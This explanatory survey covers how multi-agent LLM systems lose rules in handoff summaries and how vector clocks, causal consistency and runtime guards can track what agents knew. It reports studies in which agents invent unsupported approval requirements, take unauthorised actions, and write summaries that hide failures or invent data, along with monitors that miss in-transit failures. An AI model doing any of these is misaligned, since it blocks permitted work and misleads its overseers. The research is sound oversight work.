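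The rates depend heavily on the set-up and the model. Several conditions deliberately put pressure on the rule, for instance by placing a deadline before it, and the multi-stage summaries came from a single model response that simulated the stages. The receiving agent was also instructed not to let mere caveats stop it. Pooled over all conditions, GPT-5.4 mini never requested a forbidden action, while DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning switched on did so in 58.3% of episodes. The study shows that rules can lose their force in this way, but it does not establish how often this happens in deployed systems.

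### Addition of an unsupported rule

In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) looked for permissions and requirements that appear in a summary with no basis in the record. In one case, an agent tried to publish to "release notes for version 4.2", a target that did not exist in its task, and the system rejected the request. In its summary, the agent then told its successor to "obtain explicit approval to publish the release notes", although publishing to the real target needed no approval.

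The tasks were synthetic and came with a ledger of what each agent could do, so Chu could check the summaries against it. In new runs of the held-out tasks, unsupported restrictions appeared in 1.2% of summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4% of those by gpt-oss-20b, both small open models. False authorisations appeared in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. Two AI readers confirmed these cases, but they read only the summaries that a rule-based filter had flagged, so the true rates are probably higher.

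To test whether the unsupported sentences mattered, Chu restored the moment of the handoff and reran the successor with each one replaced by neutral filler. Across two sets of reruns, this cut the number of runs with unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 out of 120. When other sentences were replaced instead, the count was 25, and successors with the full history took no unauthorised actions. The size of the effect is uncertain because Chu pooled the two sets after seeing the results, and every summary that showed the effect came from gpt-oss-20b. In one example, a manager approved renaming a folder and later withdrew the approval, but the summary recorded only that the manager had approved it with a condition.

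Removing a false restriction from the summary had less effect than stating the true permission. In the test Chu had specified in advance, replacing the restriction with filler only reduced the number of runs in which successors sought confirmation from 126 to 119 out of 148, a difference that could easily be chance. A follow-up found a somewhat larger drop, but it depended on a few tasks. Many successors may have kept asking because they still didn't know which target was allowed. When the summary stated the true permission, they asked in 43 of 148 runs.

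Many of the invented restrictions seem to have started before anyone wrote a summary. The agents' instructions contained the sentence "Some actions need approval", and agents guessed which ones. Chu replaced it with one saying that only actions named in the rules or the user's request need approval. The share of summaries with unsupported restrictions fell from 5.0% to 1.8% on the development tasks, and from 1.8% to 0.3% on held-out ones. Agents still requested necessary approvals about as often as before. The fix changes only one sentence, but it depends on someone having written down all the approval rules.

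Larger models make related errors. Chu cites OpenAI's report that, for two models in training, 2.15% and 0.27% of compaction summaries contained instructions to hide failures or to invent missing data without disclosing it.

### Separation of a fact from the conditions on its use

Conditions such as "for the scheduler only" or "not confirmed" are easy to lose because the next agent can do its task without them. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 short scenarios in areas such as scheduling, personnel and medical administration, and measured separately how well the facts and the conditions survived a handoff. A language model scored each item as preserved (1), paraphrased (0.75), weakened (0.35) or absent (0).

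| Model | Conditions, ordinary handoffs | Conditions, 25-word limit | Facts, 25-word limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.954 | 0.690 | 0.997 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 0.880 | 0.580 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.915 | 0.557 | 0.977 |

The original conversations averaged only 29 words, so the limit required fairly small cuts, and almost all of them were to the conditions. Even a 40-word limit, which most of the conversations would presumably have met uncut, lowered Qwen3's score for conditions to 0.711.

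The wording of a condition also mattered. GPT-5 mini disclosed sensitive information in 44 of 48 outputs when the handoff contained no condition. Adding "use discretion" reduced this only to 35, while a polite request not to disclose the information reduced it to 6 and an explicit statement that it was confidential reduced it to 2. A summary that turns "do not tell customers" into "handle with care" therefore loses most of the protection.

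However, a good handoff can make a condition easier to follow than it was in the original conversation. When Wang and colleagues gave a single agent the whole conversation with its conditions intact, GPT-5 mini still disclosed the information in 20 of 48 outputs, compared with 2 of 48 after a handoff that included an explicit condition.

### What a version number leaves open

Suppose the store holds version 2 of the refund policy and version 1 of a summary written from it, and the summary wrongly describes manager approval as a formality. Every staleness check passes, because the approving agent has the latest version of the summary and the policy has not changed since the summarising agent read it. The version number identifies the summary's text but doesn't show whether it is faithful to the policy. A link from the summary to its source would identify the two texts to compare, but a checker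 would still have to compare them.

Summaries are harder to compare than numbers. Chu's rule-based filter flagged 289 summaries for false authorisations, but AI readers confirmed only 39 of them. Language models did better with narrower questions. The model that scored conditions and facts for Wang and colleagues matched human labels on 92% of 100 sampled items. Liu gave a reader model only the note and a multiple-choice question about each hidden rule, with "the note does not say" as one option. Two such readers agreed on 91% of their answers. All of these methods required someone to list in advance what the summary should contain. A shop could write such a list for its refund policy, but probably not for everything an agent learns during an investigation.

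Monitoring only for harmful actions can miss information lost in handoffs. In a test with three consecutive handoffs, Wang and colleagues found that disclosures sometimes fell at later stages because the summaries had lost both the sensitive fact and its condition.

### Rewriting from the source record

Liu advises teams to store the full record separately and show it only to the agent that is writing a new summary. On this view, the method needs extra storage but no extra context. That is true for the agent that receives the note, but the writer has to read the full record every time. In an ordinary chain, each writer reads one agent's session, so writing eight notes means reading eight sessions. Writing each note from the full record means reading 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 sessions. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of handoffs, and eventually the record no longer fits in the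 writer's context window.

A team could also skip the summary and pass on the full record. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent at 181 points and had other agents take over, some with the complete log and some with notes. The median first prompt was 87,000 characters with the log and about 10,000 with notes. Over the whole task, the difference often shrank or reversed because agents with the log had less to rediscover. Among the successors, Qwen used more total prompt tokens with the log than with free-form notes (811,000 against 602,000), Gemma used slightly fewer, and Devstral used far fewer (1.66 million against 2.30 million). Devstral also solved 49.2% of the tasks with the log and 43.6% with the notes.

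Whether it is cheaper to reread a record or maintain a summary of it depends on how long the record is and how often agents need it. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) compared rereading hospital records with maintaining extracted facts and summaries. Rereading was cheaper for short records. At about 10,000 tokens, maintaining the extracts and summaries became cheaper after 2 to 14 uses, partly because the models had run out of room and stored incomplete extracts. Rereading only the documents relevant to the task was cheapest at every length, at about 5% of the cost of full rereading for the longest records. That saving was largely due to the study's design, since Chu had lengthened the records with irrelevant documents. The result still suggests that a shop should give its summarising agent the refund policy rather than the whole archive.

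Rewriting from the source avoids the losses caused by repeated compression but probably does little about the other changes. In the study by Wang and colleagues, conditions were lost in a single summary of the original conversation. Many of the rules in the study by Sun and colleagues were no longer treated as binding after a single handoff, and the agents in Chu's compaction experiments invented restrictions while they could still see their own history. Copying a rule's exact wording into the handoff is safer than summarising it again. Wang and colleagues also attached to each fact a list of who may receive it. Disclosures fell to 0 of 48 for both of their main models, but the researchers had written the lists by hand. When 30% of the entries contained errors, the models disclosed the information in 11 and 15 of 48 outputs.

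The faulty summary also has to be removed. In the compaction experiments, Chu left a false approval in place and added the true permissions after it. When Chu had deliberately planted the false approval, successors still took the unauthorised action in 42 of 142 runs, compared with 53 when they had only the false approval. The shop's approving agent is in a similar position when its context contains both "refund limit 50" and "refunds up to 100 are allowed".

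## Vector clocks: recording which agent could have known what

The approving agent has two texts in its context, the new limit "refund limit 50" and the summary "refunds up to 100 are allowed", and each is the latest version of its record. To tell whether the summary takes the new limit into account, a checker needs to know whether the summarising agent could have seen that limit before it wrote. The times when the store saved the two records aren't enough to show this. If the summarising agent reads the old limit at 10:00, the policy agent changes it at 10:01 and the summary arrives at 10:02, the summary is the newer record but is based on the older limit. Vector clocks, which are lists of counters that software attaches to records and messages, can partly answer whether the summarising agent could have seen the new limit.

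### Happens-before

The idea behind them comes from Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*. Lamport considered processes that communicate only by sending messages. Each process goes through a sequence of events, and sending or receiving a message counts as an event. An event *a* happens before an event *b*, written *a* → *b*, in three cases:

- *a* and *b* belong to the same process, and *a* comes first
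- *a* is the sending of a message, and *b* is the receipt of that message
- some other event *c* lies between them, so that *a* → *c* and *c* → *b*

Two different events are concurrent if neither happens before the other, meaning that no chain of local steps and messages leads from either one to the other. Concurrent events may be hours apart.

To apply this to agents with a shared store, we can treat writing a record as sending a message and reading that version as receiving it. In the shop, the policy agent's write of the old limit happens before the summarising agent's read of it, which happens before the summarising agent's write of the summary. The write of the new limit is concurrent with both that read and the write of the summary, because the summarising agent has not read the new limit and the policy agent has read nothing from the summarising agent.

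### Why one counter per agent is not enough

Lamport also gave a simple way to number events. Each process keeps a counter and increases it between events. Every message carries the sender's current number, and the receiver moves its own counter past that number if necessary. This guarantees that if *a* → *b*, then *a* has the lower number.

The reverse does not hold. In the shop, the policy agent's first write gets the number 1, the summarising agent's read gets 2 and its summary gets 3. The policy agent's second write, which sets the new limit, gets 2. Since 2 is less than 3, a checker might wrongly conclude that the summary came after the new limit and took it into account.

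No other way of assigning single numbers to events would help. For a lower number to always mean "happens before", concurrent events would need equal numbers. Writing the new limit is concurrent with both reading the old limit and writing the summary, so all three events would need the same number. But reading the old limit happens before writing the summary, so it would also need a lower number.

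Lamport wanted the numbers so that processes could all put the same requests in the same order, for example to decide which one may use a shared printer next. This works if they break ties by a fixed ranking. The order of concurrent events is arbitrary, which does no harm as long as every process uses the same one.

### The rules for vector clocks

Ten years later, Fidge replaced the single number with a list of counters, one for each process, in *Timestamps in Message-Passing Systems That Preserve the Partial Ordering*. Friedemann Mattern published essentially the same method in 1989. In *Detecting Causal Relationships in Distributed Computations*, Schwarz and Mattern (1992) don't credit any one person with the idea, since several database researchers had used similar lists in the early 1980s.

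Schwarz and Mattern derive the list from causal histories. An event's causal history is the set containing that event and every event that happened before it. Attaching this set to each event would be simpler but impractical, because the sets would grow for as long as the system ran. However, each process's events occur in a fixed sequence, so a history that includes a process's fifth event must also include its first four. One number per process is therefore enough to describe the whole set.

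For agents that read and write records, the rules are:

1. All counters start at zero.
2. An agent adds one to its own counter at each of its events.
3. When it writes a record, the software attaches the agent's current list to the record as a stamp.
4. When it reads a record, the agent's list takes the larger of the two numbers in each position, its own or the stamp's, in addition to the tick for the read.

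Fidge's version also adds one to the sender's counter when a message arrives, to allow for transit time. The rules above follow the simpler version in Schwarz and Mattern.

Let *V*(*a*) be the list that belongs to event *a*. One list covers another if none of its numbers is smaller than the number in the same position of the other. The comparison test is then

*a* → *b* exactly when *V*(*b*) covers *V*(*a*) and the two lists differ.

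If each list has a larger number than the other in some position, the events are concurrent. When the checker knows which agents the events belong to, it needs to compare only one number from each list. If *a* belongs to agent *i* and *b* to another agent *j*, then *a* → *b* exactly when the number in position *i* of *V*(*b*) is at least as large as the one in *V*(*a*), because agent *j* can only have obtained that number through a chain that started at *a* or a later event of agent *i*.

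### The refund example in numbers

The lists below are in the order [policy, summary, approver], and each agent adds one to its own counter at every read and write. The last column gives the number that Lamport's single counter would produce.

| Event | Vector clock | Single counter |
|---|---|---|
| The policy agent writes "refund limit 100" | [1,0,0] | 1 |
| The summarising agent reads it | [1,1,0] | 2 |
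| The summarising agent writes "refunds up to 100 are allowed" | [1,2,0] | 3 |
| The policy agent writes "refund limit 50" | [2,0,0] | 2 |
| The approving agent reads the summary | [1,2,1] | 4 |
| The approving agent reads the new limit | [2,2,2] | 5 |

The new limit's stamp is higher in the policy position (2 against 1) and the summary's is higher in the summary position (2 against 0), so the two writes are concurrent. The stamps depend only on what each agent had read, so they would be the same whether the policy agent changed the limit a minute before the summary arrived in the store or an hour after.

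After its second read, the approving agent's clock is [2,2,2], which covers every stamp in the store, so by that measure the agent is up to date. But the outdated summary is still in its context, and the agent may pay out the 80 because of it. The clock shows which events could have reached the agent, but not which of the texts in its context still applies.

The stamps on the records do reveal the problem. The new limit has a 2 in the policy position, so a summary that reflected it would have at least a 2 there, but the existing summary has a 1. Software that compares the two stamps can flag the summary before the approving agent decides, without interpreting either text.

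The check should test whether the summary's stamp covers the limit's stamp, not just whether the two are concurrent. Suppose the policy agent had read the summary before changing the limit. Its clock would be [2,2,0] after the read and [3,2,0] after the write. The summary, at [1,2,0], would then happen before the new limit and no longer be concurrent with it, but it would be just as outdated.

### Possible influence and actual use

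Lamport describes *a* → *b* as meaning that *a* could have causally affected *b*. With agents, this relation can easily hold even when *a* had no effect on *b*.

Suppose that after lowering the limit, the policy agent also writes a record of the shop's opening hours, stamped [3,0,0]. The summarising agent reads the opening hours but not the new limit, so its clock moves from [1,2,0] to [3,3,0]. It then writes a fresh summary, stamped [3,4,0], still using the limit of 100 from its context. That stamp covers the new limit's [2,0,0], so the summary passes the check even though the summarising agent never read the new limit. The comparison is correct by the definition of happens-before, because the policy agent knew the new limit when it wrote the opening hours and could have mentioned it there.

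Comparing stamps can also raise false alarms. If the policy agent's second write had been the opening hours instead of the limit, that record would have had the stamp [2,0,0]. The refund summary's stamp would not have covered it, so the software would have raised an alarm even though a refund summary doesn't depend on opening hours. To avoid such alarms, the software has to know the summary's provenance, meaning which records it came from.

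A passing result is therefore weaker evidence than a failing one. If the summary's stamp does not cover the new limit, the limit cannot have influenced the summary, provided the software has recorded every channel between the agents. If the stamp does cover it, the summarising agent may have read the limit and followed it, read it and ignored it, or never read it. A clock also never goes down, so it still covers a record after compaction has removed the text from the agent's context.

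### Version vectors and matrix clocks

A version vector has the same form as a vector clock but belongs to a stored item. Each position counts the writes, not reads, that one agent (or one copy of the database) has made to that item. Comparing two versions' vectors shows whether one version replaces the other or two agents changed the item independently.

A version vector can catch the lost update described earlier, in which two agents added complaints to the same list. Suppose both start from a list with the version vector [1,0]. The first agent saves its version as [2,0] and the second saves its own as [1,1]. Neither vector covers the other, so the store can keep both versions until somebody combines them. If the first agent combines them, the new list gets the vector [3,1], which covers both.

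Version vectors would not detect the outdated refund summary. The limit and the summary are separate records, and each has only one writer. Every new version properly replaces the one before it, so the store detects no conflict.

A matrix clock contains more information than a vector clock. Each agent keeps its own vector together with the latest vector it has learned of for each of the others. Suppose the approving agent, at [2,2,3], records its decision on the refund, and the policy agent reads that record. The policy agent then has this matrix:

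| Agent | Policy | Summary | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy agent's own clock | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Summarising agent's clock, as far as known | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Approving agent's clock, as far as known | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The first column shows that the approving agent's clock covers the policy agent's second event, the new limit, while the summarising agent's last known clock does not. The policy agent could then send the summarising agent a notice. Databases use the same kind of column to check that every copy has received an old log entry before deleting it. But a matrix for *n* agents has *n*² numbers, so a team of 32 would need 1,024 counters instead of a vector's 32. The approving agent's row also still shows only that news of the limit could have reached that agent.

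### A merge decision that depends on the causal past

So far, an outside checker has compared the stamps. An agent's own software can also use them to decide what the agent does next. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) builds such checks into ZipperGen, a framework that derives each agent's part from one overall workflow written by a developer. The checks are guards, conditions that the software evaluates when an agent reaches a branch or a loop.

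In this example, a team of agents reviews code changes. A TestRunner runs the tests, a Security agent looks for vulnerabilities, and a Committer decides whether to merge a proposed change, called the candidate. The two reviewers work in parallel and may send corrections after their first report. The Committer should merge only if both reviewers have approved this candidate and it sees no later objection.

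For each reviewer, the guard has two parts. One compares the candidate in the reviewer's latest visible state with the candidate that the Committer is considering. Without it, a test result for an older version of the code could justify merging a newer one. The other part concerns the reviewer's history. For the TestRunner it is

@TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed).

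The @ operator moves evaluation to the latest TestRunner event visible to the Committer, meaning the latest one that happens before the Committer's decision. S stands for "since", so the condition holds if the status was "passed" at some event and has been neither "failed" nor "pending" at any later event up to that latest visible event. The TestRunner sets its status to "pending" whenever it begins a new candidate, so a pass from the previous candidate no longer counts. Further checking after a pass doesn't cancel the pass.

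If the Committer has received nothing from the TestRunner, directly or through other agents, every condition about the TestRunner's state counts as false and the guard blocks the merge. Developers need to be careful when they negate these conditions, because a guard that required only the absence of a visible failure would be true before the TestRunner had reported anything.

### How the monitor evaluates the guard

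The Committer can evaluate "since" without a copy of the TestRunner's history. The condition is true at an event if the status is "passed" at that event, or if the status is acceptable and the condition was true at the TestRunner's preceding event. Each agent's monitor can therefore update the result at each event and store only the previous value.

The monitor keeps a vector clock and two tables. One table contains the truth value of every part of every guard at each agent's latest visible event. The other contains the few variable values that guards need to compare, such as the candidate. Every message carries the sender's clock and tables. When a message arrives, the monitor copies table rows only for agents whose counter is higher in the message than in its own clock. It then increments its own counter, updates the agent's local variables and evaluates the guards again. If two messages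 arrive in the wrong order, the older one cannot overwrite newer information because none of its counters are higher.

Bollig proved that the monitor always computes the value that the logic assigns to a guard at a given event. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the argument. The checked version represents the tables as mathematical functions, so the proof does not cover the Python code that runs in ZipperGen. The proof also assumes that each message delivers the clock and tables exactly as the sender's monitor produced them, so it does not cover dishonest clocks.

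The overhead is small. For the complete merge guard with four agents, the monitor took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. Bollig also measured larger artificial cases:

| Agents | Conditions in the guard | Variables | Time to process a message (ms) | Added data per message (KB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 0.154 | 1.1 |
| 32 | 16 | 4 | 0.557 | 17.0 |
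| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.102 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 64 | 4 | 0.764 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 128 | 128 | 2.903 | 58.0 |

These times exclude encoding, sending and storing the data, but three milliseconds hardly matter next to the seconds or minutes a model spends generating. Ordinary monitoring software handles the tables, so they don't need to take up space in any agent's context window.

Writing a correct guard may be harder than running one. Bollig asked GPT-6 Astra, working through Codex, to write two workflows from short descriptions, three times each. The easier workflow only had to look up a value held by another agent, and all three attempts succeeded. The other needed a "since" condition about a remote agent's history. In one attempt, the model placed "since" outside the @ operator, so the guard examined the history of the agent making the decision instead of the agent that had run the checks. The model found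 the mistake through its own tests and corrected it. All three final versions gave the right answer for all 27 possible sequences of three status updates. Neither task tested whether the model would remember to compare candidates.

### A failed test still in transit

A correct guard can still approve a bad merge. In Bollig's example, the Committer receives the TestRunner's report that the required tests have passed. A further test then fails, and the TestRunner sends a correction. Before the correction arrives, the Committer receives the merge proposal and evaluates the guard. The latest TestRunner state it can see is still the pass, which is for the right candidate, so the guard is true and the Committer merges the change.

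The correctness theorem holds throughout, because it concerns what the Committer could see. An observer with a single log of all events in the order they were sent would have seen the failure first and blocked the merge. The Committer has no such log when it decides.

Its vector clock gives no warning either. As Schwarz and Mattern explain, an agent's own entry is exact, while its entries for others are only the best estimates the agent could obtain from messages. In the shop, an approving agent that has read only the summary has the clock [1,2,1], whether the policy agent has since changed the limit once, ten times or never. To find out, the approving agent would have to read the limit again or ask the policy agent and wait for a reply. Vector clocks can also support rules about the order in which a store shows its writes, but these don't make updates arrive sooner.

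### The size of the clock

A vector clock needs one counter for each agent, and researchers have long looked for something smaller. Charron-Bost (1990), in *Concerning the size of clocks*, showed that if we know only the number of processes in a system, *n*, its vector clocks need at least *n* entries.

An example shows why. Suppose each of *n* agents writes a note. Each agent then reads all the notes except one colleague's and writes a report, with a different colleague left out each time. Call the omitted note *i* and the report written without it report *i*. These two are concurrent, so at least one position in the stamps must have a larger number for note *i* than for report *i*. No position can do this for two pairs at once. If one did so for pairs *i* and *j*, its numbers would have to satisfy

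note *i* ≤ report *j* < note *j* ≤ report *i* < note *i*,

which is impossible. The two "≤" steps hold because the author of report *j* read note *i*, and the author of report *i* read note *j*. The *n* pairs therefore need *n* different positions.

This argument applies to lists of numbers that software compares position by position. Schwarz and Mattern note that one could pack a whole list into a single enormous number, but this would save no space. They thought it unlikely that a different kind of comparison would allow much smaller stamps, but said that proving how much information a stamp must contain was an open problem. *Causality Is Expensive (and What To Do About It)*, a blog post written 23 years after the lower bound, reports no better scheme.

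For a team of agents, the length of the list is seldom the main source of overhead. In Bollig's case with 32 agents, each message carried 32 counters and 1,120 table entries for the guard, so the tables made up nearly all of the 17 kilobytes.

Larger systems can reduce the traffic in other ways. Schwarz and Mattern describe a method by Singhal and Kshemkalyani in which a process sends only the counters that have changed since its last message to the same recipient. This works only if messages arrive in the order they were sent, and the recipient can't compare two messages from their shortened stamps alone. Fowler and Zwaenepoel's method attaches a single number to each message and reconstructs the full vectors from the logs later. This could suit someone investigating last week's wrong refund, but it would be too slow for a guard that has to decide immediately whether to pay.

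### Agents that start and stop during a run

The rules above assume a fixed team, but a lead agent may launch sub-agents that run for only a few minutes. Fidge solves this by letting the list grow. An agent adds a position when it first receives something that originated with a new agent, and a missing position counts as zero.

Shrinking the list again is harder. Suppose the summarising agent shuts down and the software removes its position from the approving agent's clock, which turns [2,2,2] into [2,0,2]. The clock no longer covers the summary's stamp of [1,2,0], so a record that the approving agent has already read looks new. Reusing the position for a new agent is no safer if that agent starts counting from zero, because its first two events would look like ones that others had already seen. If a lead agent launches 200 sub-agents in a day, the clock may end up with 200 positions even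 if the team never had more than five members at once.

Version vectors in databases have the same problem. Riak (2010), a distributed database project, describes how they can grow without bound when every client has its own entry. One remedy is to keep an entry for each server that handles writes instead, since there are usually fewer servers than clients. But if two agents edit the same old version through one server, and the server numbers their edits 2 and 3, the second edit appears to replace the first and the vector hides the conflict between them.

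Interval tree clocks give each agent a share of an interval instead of a fixed position in a vector. The first agent owns the whole interval from 0 to 1. When it launches another agent, it gives away part of its share, perhaps the half from ½ to 1, which the new agent can later divide again. A stamp assigns a height to every part of the interval, and an agent records an event by raising the height somewhere within its own share. One stamp covers another if it is at least as high everywhere, just as one vector covers another if it is at least as large in every position.

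When an agent finishes, it hands its share and history to another agent. The software can then merge neighbouring parts that have the same height, so the stamp can become smaller again. Agents can also launch new agents without getting identities for them from a central registry. But if an agent crashes before handing back its share, that part of the interval stays out of use unless the software can establish that the agent has stopped.

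### What to count as an event

Lamport notes that the order of events depends on what counts as an event. Receiving a message could mean that the computer has set a flag or that a program has handled the message, and programs may handle messages in a different order from the one in which they arrive. The same choice applies to agents with mailboxes. If the software advances an agent's clock when a correction reaches the mailbox, the clock covers the correction before the text is in the model's context window. Advancing the clock when the text enters the context window gives a closer record of what the agent could have used.

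Events can also be too coarse. Suppose the approving agent reads the summary, pays out the 80 and only then reads the new limit. If each action gets its own tick, the payment has the clock [1,2,2], which shows that the new limit could not have influenced it. If the software treats the whole turn as one event and merges everything the agent read during it, the payment gets [2,2,1], and the agent appears to have read the new limit before paying. Finer events add little overhead, since they make the numbers larger but not the list longer. However, the software has to intercept every read and write, and decide whether receiving the first 20 lines of a file counts as reading it.

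Vector clocks miss influences that aren't recorded as events. Lamport's example is a person who enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who enters another request on a different computer. The system may put the friend's request first because it has no record of the call. In the shop, a manager could lower the limit through the policy agent and then tell the approving agent about it in a chat that the store doesn't log. The vector clocks would indicate that the new limit could not have influenced the approving agent's next decision, even if the agent had refused the 80 because of it.

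Lamport suggests two remedies. The caller can pass on the timestamp of the first request, so that the friend can ask for a later one, or the computers can use physical clocks that are synchronised closely enough. With the first remedy, the shop manager's message would include the stamp of the new limit, and the approving agent's software would merge it as if the agent had read the record. This works only if people remember to include the stamp. Synchronised clocks need no such effort and would show that the manager changed the limit before the agent decided, but they would not show whether the agent had heard about it.

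## Causal consistency and stronger guarantees for the shared store

When a store keeps several copies of its data, an agent may see a summary before the new limit it is based on has reached that agent's copy. Vector clocks can reveal this, and a store can prevent it by hiding the summary until the limit is readable. Database researchers call this guarantee causal consistency. Stronger guarantees also restrict what agents may do at the same time, and they usually require more coordination between copies.

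### What causal consistency requires

Ahamad and colleagues developed the definition in the early 1990s under the name causal memory. According to their abstract, which *Paper reading* (2021) reproduces, processes must agree only on the order of causally related operations. This allows more concurrent work than stricter kinds of memory do.

Kaempfer's *Causal Memory* defines causal consistency formally using sequences of operations. Causal order here means happens-before, with each read ordered after the write whose value it returned. A history is causally consistent if, for each agent, that agent's reads and writes and all the other agents' writes can be arranged in a single sequence that respects causal order and in which every read returns the latest value written to that record. Different agents can have different sequences.

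This definition forbids the following history:

1. The policy agent changes the refund limit from 100 to 50.
2. The summarising agent reads 50 and writes "refunds up to 50 are allowed".
3. The approving agent reads this summary, then reads the limit and gets 100.

In any valid sequence for the approving agent, the write of 50 comes before the summary, which comes before the agent's read of the limit, so the read would have to return 50.

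Now suppose the shop has two policy agents. One changes the limit to 50 while the other changes it to 70, and neither has read the other's change. One approving agent reads 50 and later 70, while a second reads 70 and later 50. Causal consistency allows this because the two writes are concurrent, so the approving agents can see them in different orders. If a customer then asks for 60, the first approving agent approves and the second refuses. The original definition doesn't require the two ever to agree.

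The guarantee also sets no deadline for the new limit to become visible, so an approving agent that has read nothing connected with that limit can keep reading the old value of 100. The guarantee covers only what a read returns, so an old limit can also stay in an agent's context.

A store that keeps a single copy of its data and handles one operation at a time is automatically causally consistent. The guarantee therefore matters mainly to teams whose agents use caches, local stores or several copies of a database.

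### Guarantees for a single session

In 1994, Terry, Demers and colleagues proposed four narrower guarantees in *Session Guarantees for Weakly Consistent Replicated Data*. Each applies to one application's reads and writes, called a session, even if different servers handle them.

| Guarantee | In the shop |
|---|---|
| Read your writes | After lowering the limit to 50, the policy agent does not get the old 100 when it checks |
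| Monotonic reads | Once the approving agent has read 50, a later read does not return the earlier 100 |
| Writes follow reads | If an agent reads the limit of 50 and writes a summary, every copy of the store receives the limit first |
| Monotonic writes | If the policy agent lowers the limit and then posts a notice about it, every copy receives the limit first |

With agents, it is hard to decide where a session ends. When one agent hands work to another, the store may treat the successor as a new client that has never read or written anything. The successor could then read a version older than the one described in its handoff note.

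Ordinary cloud software has a similar problem when consecutive steps of a job run on different machines. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (*CausalMesh*, 2025) built a two-step job on Amazon's cloud in which the second step read what the first had just written. With one cache server, the read was always correct. With eight, up to 14.2% of runs went wrong because an update could take as long as a second to reach every server. An agent that generates for a minute before its first read would usually see the update, but one that starts by reading the store might not.

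### How a store holds back a write

CausalMesh prevents these errors by giving each server two caches. One accepts new writes and the other answers reads. Zhang and colleagues mention the case of a user who removes someone from an access list and then posts a sensitive file. In the shop, the policy agent might remove a contractor's agent from the list and then store a confidential price list:

1. The policy agent changes the access list through server 1, which puts the change in its write cache and confirms it immediately.
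2. The agent's next step runs on server 2, where it stores the price list. This write depends on the change to the access list.
3. The servers pass both writes along a chain that connects them all, in two rounds.
4. The contractor's agent asks server 3 for the price list. Even if the file has already arrived there, it is still in the write cache, so the agent finds nothing.
5. When the two rounds are complete, server 3 moves the price list into its read cache together with everything on which it depends. The price list never becomes readable under the old access list.

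The second round fixes an error in the original design. With one round, a server could make a write readable before all the others had seen its dependencies. Zhang and colleagues had tested that design with a model checker, which explores every possible run of a small system, but the error appears only in larger systems. They found it later, while trying to prove the design correct for any number of clients and servers.

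CausalMesh answers every read without waiting for another server, and its median response time was up to 59% lower than that of two earlier causal caches. This speedup would probably affect agents less than the extra time before new writes appear.

### Copies that agree on a contradictory text

The two approving agents with limits of 50 and 70 also need convergence, which guarantees that all copies eventually reach the same state. CausalMesh provides both causal consistency and convergence, a combination that Zhang and colleagues call causal+ consistency. The store still needs a rule for handling concurrent writes. Jepsen describes a later definition of causal consistency that leaves this rule to whoever builds the store. The store could keep the write with the later timestamp, or return both values and let the reader decide.

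Conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs) build such a rule into the data. Each type has a merge operation that gives the same result whatever order the updates arrive in. In a shared set of open complaints, for example, the merge can keep every complaint that anyone has added.

Agents with identical copies of a text can still follow different rules. Suppose one policy agent adds "Refunds above 50 need a manager" to the refund policy while another adds "Approvers may pay up to 70 on their own". A CRDT for text keeps both sentences, and every copy of the policy becomes identical. Two approving agents can then read the same contradictory policy and follow different sentences. The store reports no conflict because it has already merged the two edits.

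Merging doesn't prevent stale generation either. Khan modelled CodeCRDT, which uses CRDTs to let agents write code in parallel, and found that the error can still occur.

### Facts that only accumulate

Some tasks need neither locks nor merge rules. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5* (Meiklejohn, 2026) applies Hellerstein and Alvaro's CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity") to teams of agents. A program is monotonic if new information can add to its conclusions but never overturn them. Under the theorem, machines can run a program consistently without coordinating if and only if it is monotonic.

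"Has any customer reported a damaged parcel?" is a monotonic question. Once an agent finds one report, the answer is yes, and later reports can't change it. "Are all complaints closed?" is not monotonic, because an agent that has found only closed complaints may not have received an open one yet. Being sure that no complaints are missing requires coordination.

Meiklejohn uses the theorem to explain an experiment by Ou, Vaduguru and Fried, in which agents planned trips using a shared notebook that they could only add to. The notebook reduced hallucination errors by 18%. Meiklejohn argues that it worked without locks because no agent could retract anything. This is plausible, but the experiment compared these agents with agents that had no notebook, not with agents that could edit one.

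Even when agents only add to a notebook, not every use of it is monotonic. If the policy agent adds "the limit is now 50" below "the limit is 100", the file has only gained a line, but the answer to "what is the limit?" has changed. An agent that has received only the first line will approve the 80. Withdrawing an entry by adding a new one has the same weakness, since a reader can't rule out a withdrawal that hasn't arrived.

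### Snapshot isolation, serializability and locks

Databases can group several reads and writes into a transaction, whose writes take effect together or not at all. Isolation levels are rules for transactions that overlap in time. Under snapshot isolation, a transaction reads from a fixed picture of the store and fails if another transaction has meanwhile changed a record that it also writes. Serializability requires the result to match that of running the transactions one at a time in some order. With locking, a transaction reserves the records it needs and makes others wait.

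Two cases show how these rules differ. In the first, the refund limit falls from 100 to 50 while the approving agent is generating its approval of 80. In the second, two approving agents share a daily budget of 100, and each keeps its own record of what it has paid. Both read that neither has paid anything, and each approves 80.

| Rule | The limit falls during the approval | Two agents share a budget |
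|---|---|---|
| Snapshot isolation | The approval stands | Both approvals stand, because the agents wrote different records |
| Serializability | The approval may stand, as if it had come before the change | At most one approval stands |
| Check at the end that nothing the agent read has changed | The agent has to decide again | The slower agent has to decide again |
| Locks on everything the agent reads | The change waits until the approval is complete | One agent waits, then sees the other's payment |

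Serializability can permit the refund of 80 because one valid order puts the approval before the limit change. A shop that wants each payment to follow the limit in force at the time needs a stricter rule. Even an accurate snapshot can go stale while the agent generates its output, so the software Khan recommends checks at the end of every step that nothing the agent read has changed. Khan calls this serializable snapshot isolation, although the check is stricter than serializability requires.

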